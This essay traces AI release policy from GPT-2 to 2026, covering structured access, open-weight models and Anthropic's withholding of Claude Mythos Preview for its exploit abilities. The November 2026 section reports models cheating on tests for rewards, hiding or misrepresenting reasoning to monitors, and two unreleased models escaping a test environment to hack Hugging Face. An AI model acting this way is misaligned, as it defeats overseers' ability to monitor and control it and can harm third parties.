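Leading AI developers became more closed after GPT-2, and several copied OpenAI's methods. But the biggest companies would probably have kept their best models private anyway, because the models cost millions of dollars to train and were valuable to sell. OpenAI most clearly influenced how companies sold access, since GPT-3's API gave them a working example. The most capable models now usually have closed weights, but many other developers, especially in China, publish their models' weights.

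### Did access close after GPT-2?

Solaiman put publicly known generative AI systems from 2018 to 2022 on a timeline and sorted them by her six levels of access. She found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally near the open end of her scale, while more powerful ones tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. Image, audio and video generators followed a similar pattern. After 2021, both the number of these systems and the number that developers kept closed rose sharply.

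In her data, Google and DeepMind most often gave outsiders no access to their systems, while OpenAI most often chose something between fully closed and fully open. The most open systems came mainly from small organisations founded to be open.

Solaiman covered 26 developers and took the systems from lists compiled by other researchers, which she says are not exhaustive. She left out fine-tuned versions and classified each system by its original release, so later changes don't appear. Systems that companies never announced are also missing, so she may have undercounted the closed ones.

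The timeline is good evidence that access became more restricted after GPT-2, but weak evidence that GPT-2 was the cause. It includes only about a year of earlier releases, and the best-known language models of that year had at most 340 million parameters. Models became much larger at about the same time as they became more closed, so the timeline can't show how a company would have treated a model with 100 billion parameters if OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full from the start.

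### Who copied the staged release?

Some developers copied OpenAI. By August 2019, according to OpenAI, Hugging Face and the Grover team had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, and pointed out that this was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. The idea of reviewing a project before publishing it also spread. Solaiman and colleagues reported that Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had used a Partnership on AI committee to help design a public contest for detecting deepfakes.

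However, the delay these developers copied was temporary. OpenAI hoped its staged release would help the developers of future powerful models, but OpenAI itself did not use the process for GPT-3 seven months later.

Microsoft tried a different kind of partial release in 2019 with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Its researchers published the weights but left out the last piece of code needed to generate text. This made the model unusable except to people who found substitute code online, who could then use all of it, including the offensive replies.

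Salesforce rejected the delay altogether. In *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, it said it was releasing several full-sized versions of CTRL to encourage transparency, reproducibility and a "facts-based discussion about artificial text generation". Salesforce had trained CTRL on web pages labelled with their addresses, so a user could invent an address and the model would write a page to match. The paper *CTRL* (2019) gives the example of a made-up CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister. When the address contained a 2007 date, CTRL wrote about George W. Bush. With 2014 it named Barack Obama and David Cameron, and with 2018 Donald Trump and Theresa May.

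Some developers followed OpenAI's example in 2019 and withheld their models, but most of them released the models months later. Other developers did not follow it.

### How GPT-3's API became a model for others

OpenAI's way of releasing GPT-3 had a longer influence. AI21 Labs and Cohere, a Canadian start-up, also began selling access to large language models through APIs. In June 2022 the three companies published joint advice for other developers, *Best practices for deploying language models*. They recommended banning spam, fraud and astroturfing, and enforcing the bans with limits on use, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch. OpenAI had used all of these controls with GPT-3. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft stated their support for the advice.

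The three companies hoped their principles would be useful "regardless of release strategy" and did not tell anyone to keep weights private. But they based the advice on their experience of running APIs, and much of it, including monitoring, works only through an API.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, made a general policy out of what OpenAI had done with GPT-3. By structured access he means letting people use an AI system through a controlled connection that stops them from misusing it, and also from getting around the controls by altering or copying the system. It needs two sets of controls:

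- Controls on use decide who may use the system, for what and how much. They can be part of the model itself, such as training that leaves out a dangerous ability, or part of the service, such as checks on customers.
- Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing those limits. The simplest is to keep the weights and training code private.

Shevlane compares this to laboratories that make DNA to order. A customer can get useful DNA without owning the machine that makes it, and the laboratory can check each order for anything that might help make a biological weapon.

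He argues that most of the debate since GPT-2 had been about the wrong question, which was what information to publish and what to hold back. Using DialoGPT as his example, he says that instructions for using a powerful tool cannot be divided neatly into safe and dangerous parts, because a person either knows too little to use the tool or knows enough to use it for anything. He doesn't count GPT-2 as structured access either, because OpenAI controlled it only by model size, and the smaller models were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news.

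An API avoids this problem because it lets people use the model without getting its weights. Shevlane describes how a developer could use GPT-3 to build a chatbot that discusses only mathematics. The developer puts a few sample questions in the prompt, including one about a presidential election that the chatbot declines to answer. GPT-3 will then probably decline other off-topic questions. OpenAI can check the prompts later to see whether the developer has removed the restriction.

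One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power evenly. Each user can do as they like with it but gains no say in what anyone else does. Some tools also mainly help people who are already powerful, as with AI surveillance software, which an employer can use on employees but an employee cannot use on the boss.

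This shows that wide availability differs from democratic control, but it does not justify leaving the decisions to a company in the meantime, as happened with GPT-3. Shevlane also wanted developers to let researchers examine a model's inner workings through a secure connection, which GPT-3's first users could not do.

Shevlane's paper cannot have caused the first wave of closed models, which came earlier. It gave developers and policy researchers a reason other than profit to keep weights private, although he acknowledges that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial.

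### Would large models have stayed closed anyway?

Before GPT-3, Google and Microsoft each announced a large language model without publishing its weights. Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, in January 2020, and Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion, in February. The companies may have been influenced by GPT-2's release, but they could not have been copying OpenAI's API, which opened in June.

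In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies for Rethink Priorities from 2022, Ben Cottier looked for models of GPT-3's general type that had taken at least 10²³ calculations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He found nine that other developers had built before May 2022, and none of those developers had made the weights widely available.

DeepMind's Gopher is the clearest case of a closed model that did not simply follow OpenAI's example. It was ready in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and was better than GPT-3. DeepMind did not publish the Gopher paper until December 2021. Cottier attributes about nine months of the wait to deliberate delay, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Even after publication, DeepMind did not sell access to Gopher as OpenAI had with GPT-3.

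Cottier lists four incentives for a leading developer to be closed: keeping its technical lead, protecting its intellectual property, avoiding regulators' attention, and reducing the harm and bad publicity from misuse. Only the last has much to do with the reasons OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-2. All four get stronger as models improve. In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less than they had in the previous three years.

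The cost of training gave companies more to protect. Cottier estimated what OpenAI spent on GPT-3 and what Meta spent two years later on OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3. He was 90% confident that each range in the table contained the true figure.

| Estimate | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
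| All computing, including experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Offering a model through an API protects an investment of this size better than publishing the weights, though rivals can still train their own models on its answers, and thieves can try to steal the weights.

OpenAI may also have encouraged closed weights indirectly, by showing competitors that large language models were worth competing over and so giving them a reason to keep their own private. According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3. They had not realised how useful one would be, or how predictably language models improve with size, until OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper and earlier research on scaling. Cottier estimates that without those papers,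 another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a range of one to 18 months. On this view, publishing research on GPT-3 did more to make the field closed than withholding the model's weights.

Cottier warns that his estimates are very uncertain and come from a few cases. He also favours slowing the spread of advanced AI, so he sees more closure as good. But his evidence and Solaiman's both suggest that the largest companies had their own reasons to be closed. If OpenAI had published GPT-2 and GPT-3 in full, Google would still have had a technical lead to protect.

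Meta faced the same competition and still shared OPT-175B, so closed weights were not inevitable. Meta made its money from advertising, not from selling a language model, so it lost little by sharing one. The contrast with OpenAI suggests that a company's business shapes its release policy at least as much as training costs do.

### Open-weight replies to GPT-3

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, set out to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. It released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, along with the Pile, a large training dataset. Connor Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019, co-authored the group's larger model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in 2022. That model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's total, and the group never reached its original goal.

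OpenAI both helped and hindered EleutherAI, though the group's main obstacle was computing power. Cottier estimates that the group saved about a month by using training settings from the GPT-3 paper, but lost about two months because nobody had published suitable training code, and another month because it lacked a large enough dataset and the software to prepare one.

Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and Cottier counted the two models as equally good. Meta gave the full weights only to approved applicants, but he estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get them.

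BigScience's BLOOM followed in July, and anyone could download it. Its several hundred authors included Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped publish the first copy of GPT-2, and Solaiman, who had worked on the original release. A month later Tsinghua University in Beijing and the start-up Zhipu AI announced GLM-130B, which Cottier thought was probably better than GPT-3, though people still needed approval to download it.

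Running such a model independently could be much cheaper than buying access to GPT-3, but took more skill. Rethink Priorities estimated the cost of generating 150 million English words:

| Method | Computing cost | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM on rented GPUs for 24 hours | $240 | An excellent computer science graduate with some training in language models, working for up to three months |
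| GPT-3 through OpenAI's API | $4,000 | Almost none |

A spammer who wanted one large batch of text would therefore have found GPT-3 easier to use than BLOOM, if OpenAI did not notice. A well-organised propaganda group with long-term plans could have used BLOOM to save money and avoid OpenAI's monitoring. Cottier estimated that such a group could match 1% of the world's daily tweets for a year for about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in wages.

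Closed weights and high training costs together kept most people from obtaining models like GPT-3 for two years. By contrast, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, people could already download a similar model.

Open weights became much more common from 2023. Lambert, an AI researcher who helped build a fully open family of models, begins the timeline in his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Llama 2 and models from the French company Mistral followed later that year. Most of his entries from 2025 and 2026 are Chinese, including DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3, and the GLM series from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

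These companies can publish weights and still earn money. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access to its own models even when other companies offer those models too. Some developers also protect their income with a licence. According to Lambert, a company that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. These Chinese examples weaken the claim that a developer with large computing bills must keep its weights private, though they do not prove that OpenAI would have earned enough from GPT-3 in these ways.

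### What OpenAI said about openness later

OpenAI became more secretive with GPT-4 in March 2023. It had withheld GPT-3's weights but described the model's size, design and training in detail. In its GPT-4 technical report, it left out the model's size, training data and training method, giving competition and safety as its reasons. Outsiders have to estimate such figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, or 67 times as many as GPT-3.

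Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. He expected AI to become so powerful that publishing it would be unwise, and thought this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. He had made a similar argument in his 2016 email to Musk.

Sam Altman took a different position in January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1. He wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a new strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing strategy was not its top priority.

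On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Their standard open-source licence lets people use, alter and sell them. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a better model, and kept its weights private. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. An Alibaba model whose weights had been public since July scores 145.8.

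OpenAI released a model that was weaker than both its own product and a publicly available rival, so it gave up little commercially and added little to what a malicious user could already download. This was not a return to its practice of 2019, when it eventually published its best language model.

### Who keeps weights closed in 2026?

The strongest models remain closed. The table shows some of the leading models in Epoch AI's data as of May 2026. The scores are uncertain by several points, so small differences mean little.

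| Developer | Model | Released | Epoch AI score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 | Closed |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 | Closed |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | Closed |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Open |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.1 | Closed |
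| Z.ai | GLM-5 | February 2026 | 146.6 | Open |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Open |

Some developers publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. Google DeepMind publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, and Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but sells some of its strongest only as a service. Meta, the best-known American supporter of open weights, launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it "a clean break" from Llama. Meta has since published Muse Spark Open, with a revenue limit like Kimi K3's.

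The order near the top changes with each release. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, were closed and the next four were open. By mid-October the top eight were all closed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Researchers measure how far open models trail closed ones by how long ago a closed model first did equally well. Besides Epoch AI's overall index, they have used several narrower comparisons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for hacking skills, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used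 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

| Comparison | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | 4–5 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 4–6 months |
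| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests overstate how well open models perform. Developers can tune their models to public questions, or include them in the training data by accident. But even a ten-month lag is less than half the time an open model took to match GPT-3. A company that keeps its weights closed today delays public access to a similar model by months, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

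Months can matter when models can do serious damage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai for customers, had warned in September that the same model was a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and alter it. Anthropic screens requests to its own models and can close accounts.

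Closed weights are also much less dominant in ordinary use than at the top of the rankings. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, handled more text with open models than with closed ones. Eight of its ten most used models had open or mostly open licences, and seven of them were Chinese, according to Mozilla.

That ranking leaves out people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly, so it overstates the open models' share of the whole market. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 79% said they used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it also reported that open models reached finished products less often than closed ones.

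Even developers that release their models' weights rarely release everything. Mozilla examined 16 prominent open-weight releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Companies' views on open weights tend to match their businesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open-weight AI in July 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. Nvidia expects customizable models to increase demand for its chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to closed models.

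Anthropic did not sign the letter, but later that month it joined Nvidia in opposing a blanket ban on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The US government considered a ban that summer and decided against it, so American developers can still choose whether to publish their weights.

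## Was GPT-2 a false alarm that counts against later decisions to withhold models?

OpenAI feared that people would misuse GPT-2, and then found little misuse. It is therefore fair to ask for evidence when a developer withholds another model, but GPT-2 gives little reason to assume that the new warning is false. Anthropic had much better evidence for withholding Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 than OpenAI had for GPT-2, although sceptics were right to question part of it.

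### How GPT-2 returned to the argument

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it said was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how it instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before other people had similar models.

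Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos immediately reminded writers of GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* described Anthropic as repeating OpenAI's move, but with real evidence this time. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had signed the GPT-2 announcement before they co-founded Anthropic.

Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic had added safeguards that send risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

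In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, who had criticised GPT-3 in 2020, accused the people named on the 2019 announcement of running "literally the same play for seven years", which he summed up as "Scare, hype, release."

### The case that OpenAI cried wolf

There is a serious argument behind Marcus's short post. OpenAI warned about GPT-2, held it back for nine months and then published it, and the flood of fake news did not come. People who hear a new warning should consider how the developer's earlier warnings turned out and what the developer gains from the new one. A warning about a model also advertises its abilities, and it attracts attention whether or not the danger is real. Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation rose after it announced Mythos. If developers profit from false warnings and face no penalty for them, they will issue too many, and the public will eventually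 ignore a true one.

Suppose, for example, that ten of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a developer warns about nine of those ten. If it also warns about 27 of the 90 harmless models, a quarter of its 36 warnings are correct. If it warns about 81 of the harmless models, only a tenth of its warnings are correct. Since a tenth of all new models are dangerous anyway, people learn nothing from a warning.

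One false alarm cannot show which kind of developer people are dealing with, and Marcus had only two cases, seven years apart. In between, according to The Decoder, the industry mostly stopped withholding models and instead released them after testing and adding safeguards. General warnings about AI have been much more common than withheld models. In June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* pointed out that both companies had issued such warnings in the same fortnight as they released their most powerful models and filed confidential papers to sell shares. A company loses little by issuing these warnings and more by refusing to sell a finished model, so a refusal is better evidence that it believes what it is saying.

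Marcus's account of 2019 also leaves out how uncertain OpenAI was. He called its announcement the "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post", and The Decoder also attributed the phrase to the company, but it came from headlines. OpenAI had written that people might misuse the model and that it was not sure its decision was right. A warning that something might happen is not proved wrong when it doesn't happen. But OpenAI did not give a probability, so nobody can check how good its forecast was.

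OpenAI also looked for misuse and, having found little, released the full model, as a sincere but mistaken developer would have done. Marcus treats the release as the last step of the trick. That makes his theory hard to test, because a developer that never released its model would be accused of hoarding it.

Some OpenAI staff had wanted to practise restraint on a model that might turn out to be harmless. That policy is likely to cause some unnecessary delays, which critics will remember and which will hurt the developer's reputation. But GPT-2's harmlessness is not evidence of whether a model seven years newer can break into a computer network.

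### GPT-2 and Mythos compared

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Cheap fake news, spam and impersonation | Cheap and powerful cyberattacks |
| Evidence at the announcement | Samples of convincing text | Thousands of serious flaws in real software, and working attacks |
| Early access | The smallest model for everyone, larger ones for a few research partners | About 50 organisations, later about 150 more |
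| Time from announcement to general release | 264 days | 63 days, to the release of Fable 5 |
| What the public received | The weights of the full model | A service with safeguards, using a related model |
| What the developer stood to gain | Publicity and influence over publication norms | Publicity before a possible sale of shares |
| What the delay cost the developer | Little, since it gave the model away | Sales and part of its lead over rivals |

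Mythos Preview's harm was at least partly real, whereas GPT-2's had been imaginary. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic also compared how often its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working attacks. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting the release.

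Those are the company's own results, but outsiders could test the model too. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

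Sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was not a new kind of danger. Newport pointed out in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that Anthropic's security team had already used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 exploitable flaws, some of them decades old. Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6, but not dramatically, scoring 83.1% against 66.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, but that its advantage at finding flaws was much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with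 that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer program whose developers had already used several AI scanners.

Epoch AI also considered why the public launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had matched Mythos Preview on several tests, had not led to a catastrophe. Some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On harder tests, the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at exploits. GPT-5.5's uneventful launch therefore does not prove that Mythos Preview would have been safe to release.

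The partners could also use the delay to find flaws for software makers to fix, whereas fake text had no equivalent of a software update. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Anthropic's motives are as hard to separate as OpenAI's were. By April its revenue had tripled that year to $30 billion, and a share sale might value it at nearly $800 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). A reputation for having the most powerful model was worth far more to Anthropic than it had been to OpenAI in 2019. But Anthropic also lost more by delaying than OpenAI had. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting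 until June. Amodei was defending the company against a critic and did not quantify the loss.

Simon Willison, the programmer who had tracked changes in OpenAI's mission statement, told readers that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that Anthropic's caution was justified. He thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. His approach is better than trying to guess Amodei's motives, because a warning can be true even if the company profits from it.

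### Withholding a service is a different decision

OpenAI could not reverse its decision to publish GPT-2's weights, but Anthropic could stop offering Fable 5 because it had kept the weights. Within a week of the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) called this a "White House shutdown". After almost three weeks, an agreement with the US government allowed Anthropic to offer Fable 5 again, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved customers, according to Parekh, in *Anthropic & OpenAI in Stop-and-Go US Traffic since 'The Blip 2.0'*.

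A developer that offers a model as a service can also withhold only some of its abilities, which OpenAI could not have done when it released GPT-2's weights. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI said Astra had reached this level for cybersecurity. It still planned a broad release but would at first give the strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

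This makes a long delay easier to justify for weights than for a service. A developer that is unsure about a service can start with a few customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. It needs another reason to keep everyone else out for long, such as safeguards that do not yet work. Anthropic gave this reason in April, and its head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 because it felt "more confident" in its safeguards. Outsiders can test that claim by trying to get past them. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards would initially block some legitimate scientific and security work.

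Neither approach stops rivals from releasing similar models. Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to do so in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By October, about six months after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploits. A public copy of GPT-2 took roughly as long to appear.

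### Models that may never be released

In November 2026 the argument moved beyond delaying releases. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some wanted the companies to keep such models for their own use, perhaps selling narrower products based on them. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

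The fear this time was mainly about the models' own behaviour. Mills's sources said that advanced models had learned to cheat on tests to earn rewards during training, and that some hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. GPT-2 could do nothing unless a person prompted it and used the text, so its record is not evidence about this risk. Mills's sources were anonymous, and she did not say how many employees shared their view. But OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even when this cost it money.

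Keeping a model private is also less useful against this kind of danger. OpenAI had already disclosed that two of its models, which Mills described as unreleased, had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". GPT-2, by contrast, was harmless in 2019 as long as OpenAI kept it private.

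Some politicians took Mills's report seriously, which they might not have done if GPT-2 had taught people to ignore warnings. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) quoted two Democrats, Representative Greg Casar, who wrote that the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to wait until the next year. Raw Story was collecting alarmed reactions, so its article cannot show what most politicians thought.

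### Needless delay or successful precaution?

If nothing bad happens after a delay, there may never have been any danger, or the delay may have given defenders time to deal with it. Telling these apart requires some idea of what would have happened without the delay.

The eventual release of GPT-2 is a fairly good test of whether the full model was dangerous. Anyone has been able to run it without restrictions since November 2019, and researchers have documented little deliberate misuse. The defences built during the delay were too weak to explain this, since OpenAI's own detector was not accurate enough to use alone. The full model would therefore probably have done little harm if OpenAI had released it in February 2019. Secret misuse by a government remains possible. Even if the delay was unnecessary, it could still have been reasonable, because OpenAI did not know this beforehand.

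Marcus wrote in June that "the world has not ended", but the release of Fable 5 is not the same test of the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, because the public received a version with safeguards after defenders had spent two months looking for flaws. A better test would be to give an older model the same budget and software. If it found most of the same flaws and could exploit them, Anthropic gained little by withholding the newer model.

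Attacks with GLM-5.3 or a similar public model could provide another test. If attackers seriously damaged organisations that had not fixed their software, but failed against similar organisations that had fixed the same flaws during the delay, that would be strong evidence that the precaution worked. If attackers achieved little even against unprepared organisations, the danger was probably smaller than Anthropic thought. For this comparison, the number of flaws partners fixed before GLM-5.3 appeared matters more than the 10,000 they had found by June.

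Developers could make their decisions easier to judge by stating in advance what harm they expect, how likely they think it is and what result would change their minds. OpenAI did not do this for GPT-2. For Astra, OpenAI had a written danger level, but when it announced the delay, it was rewriting the document that contained that level.
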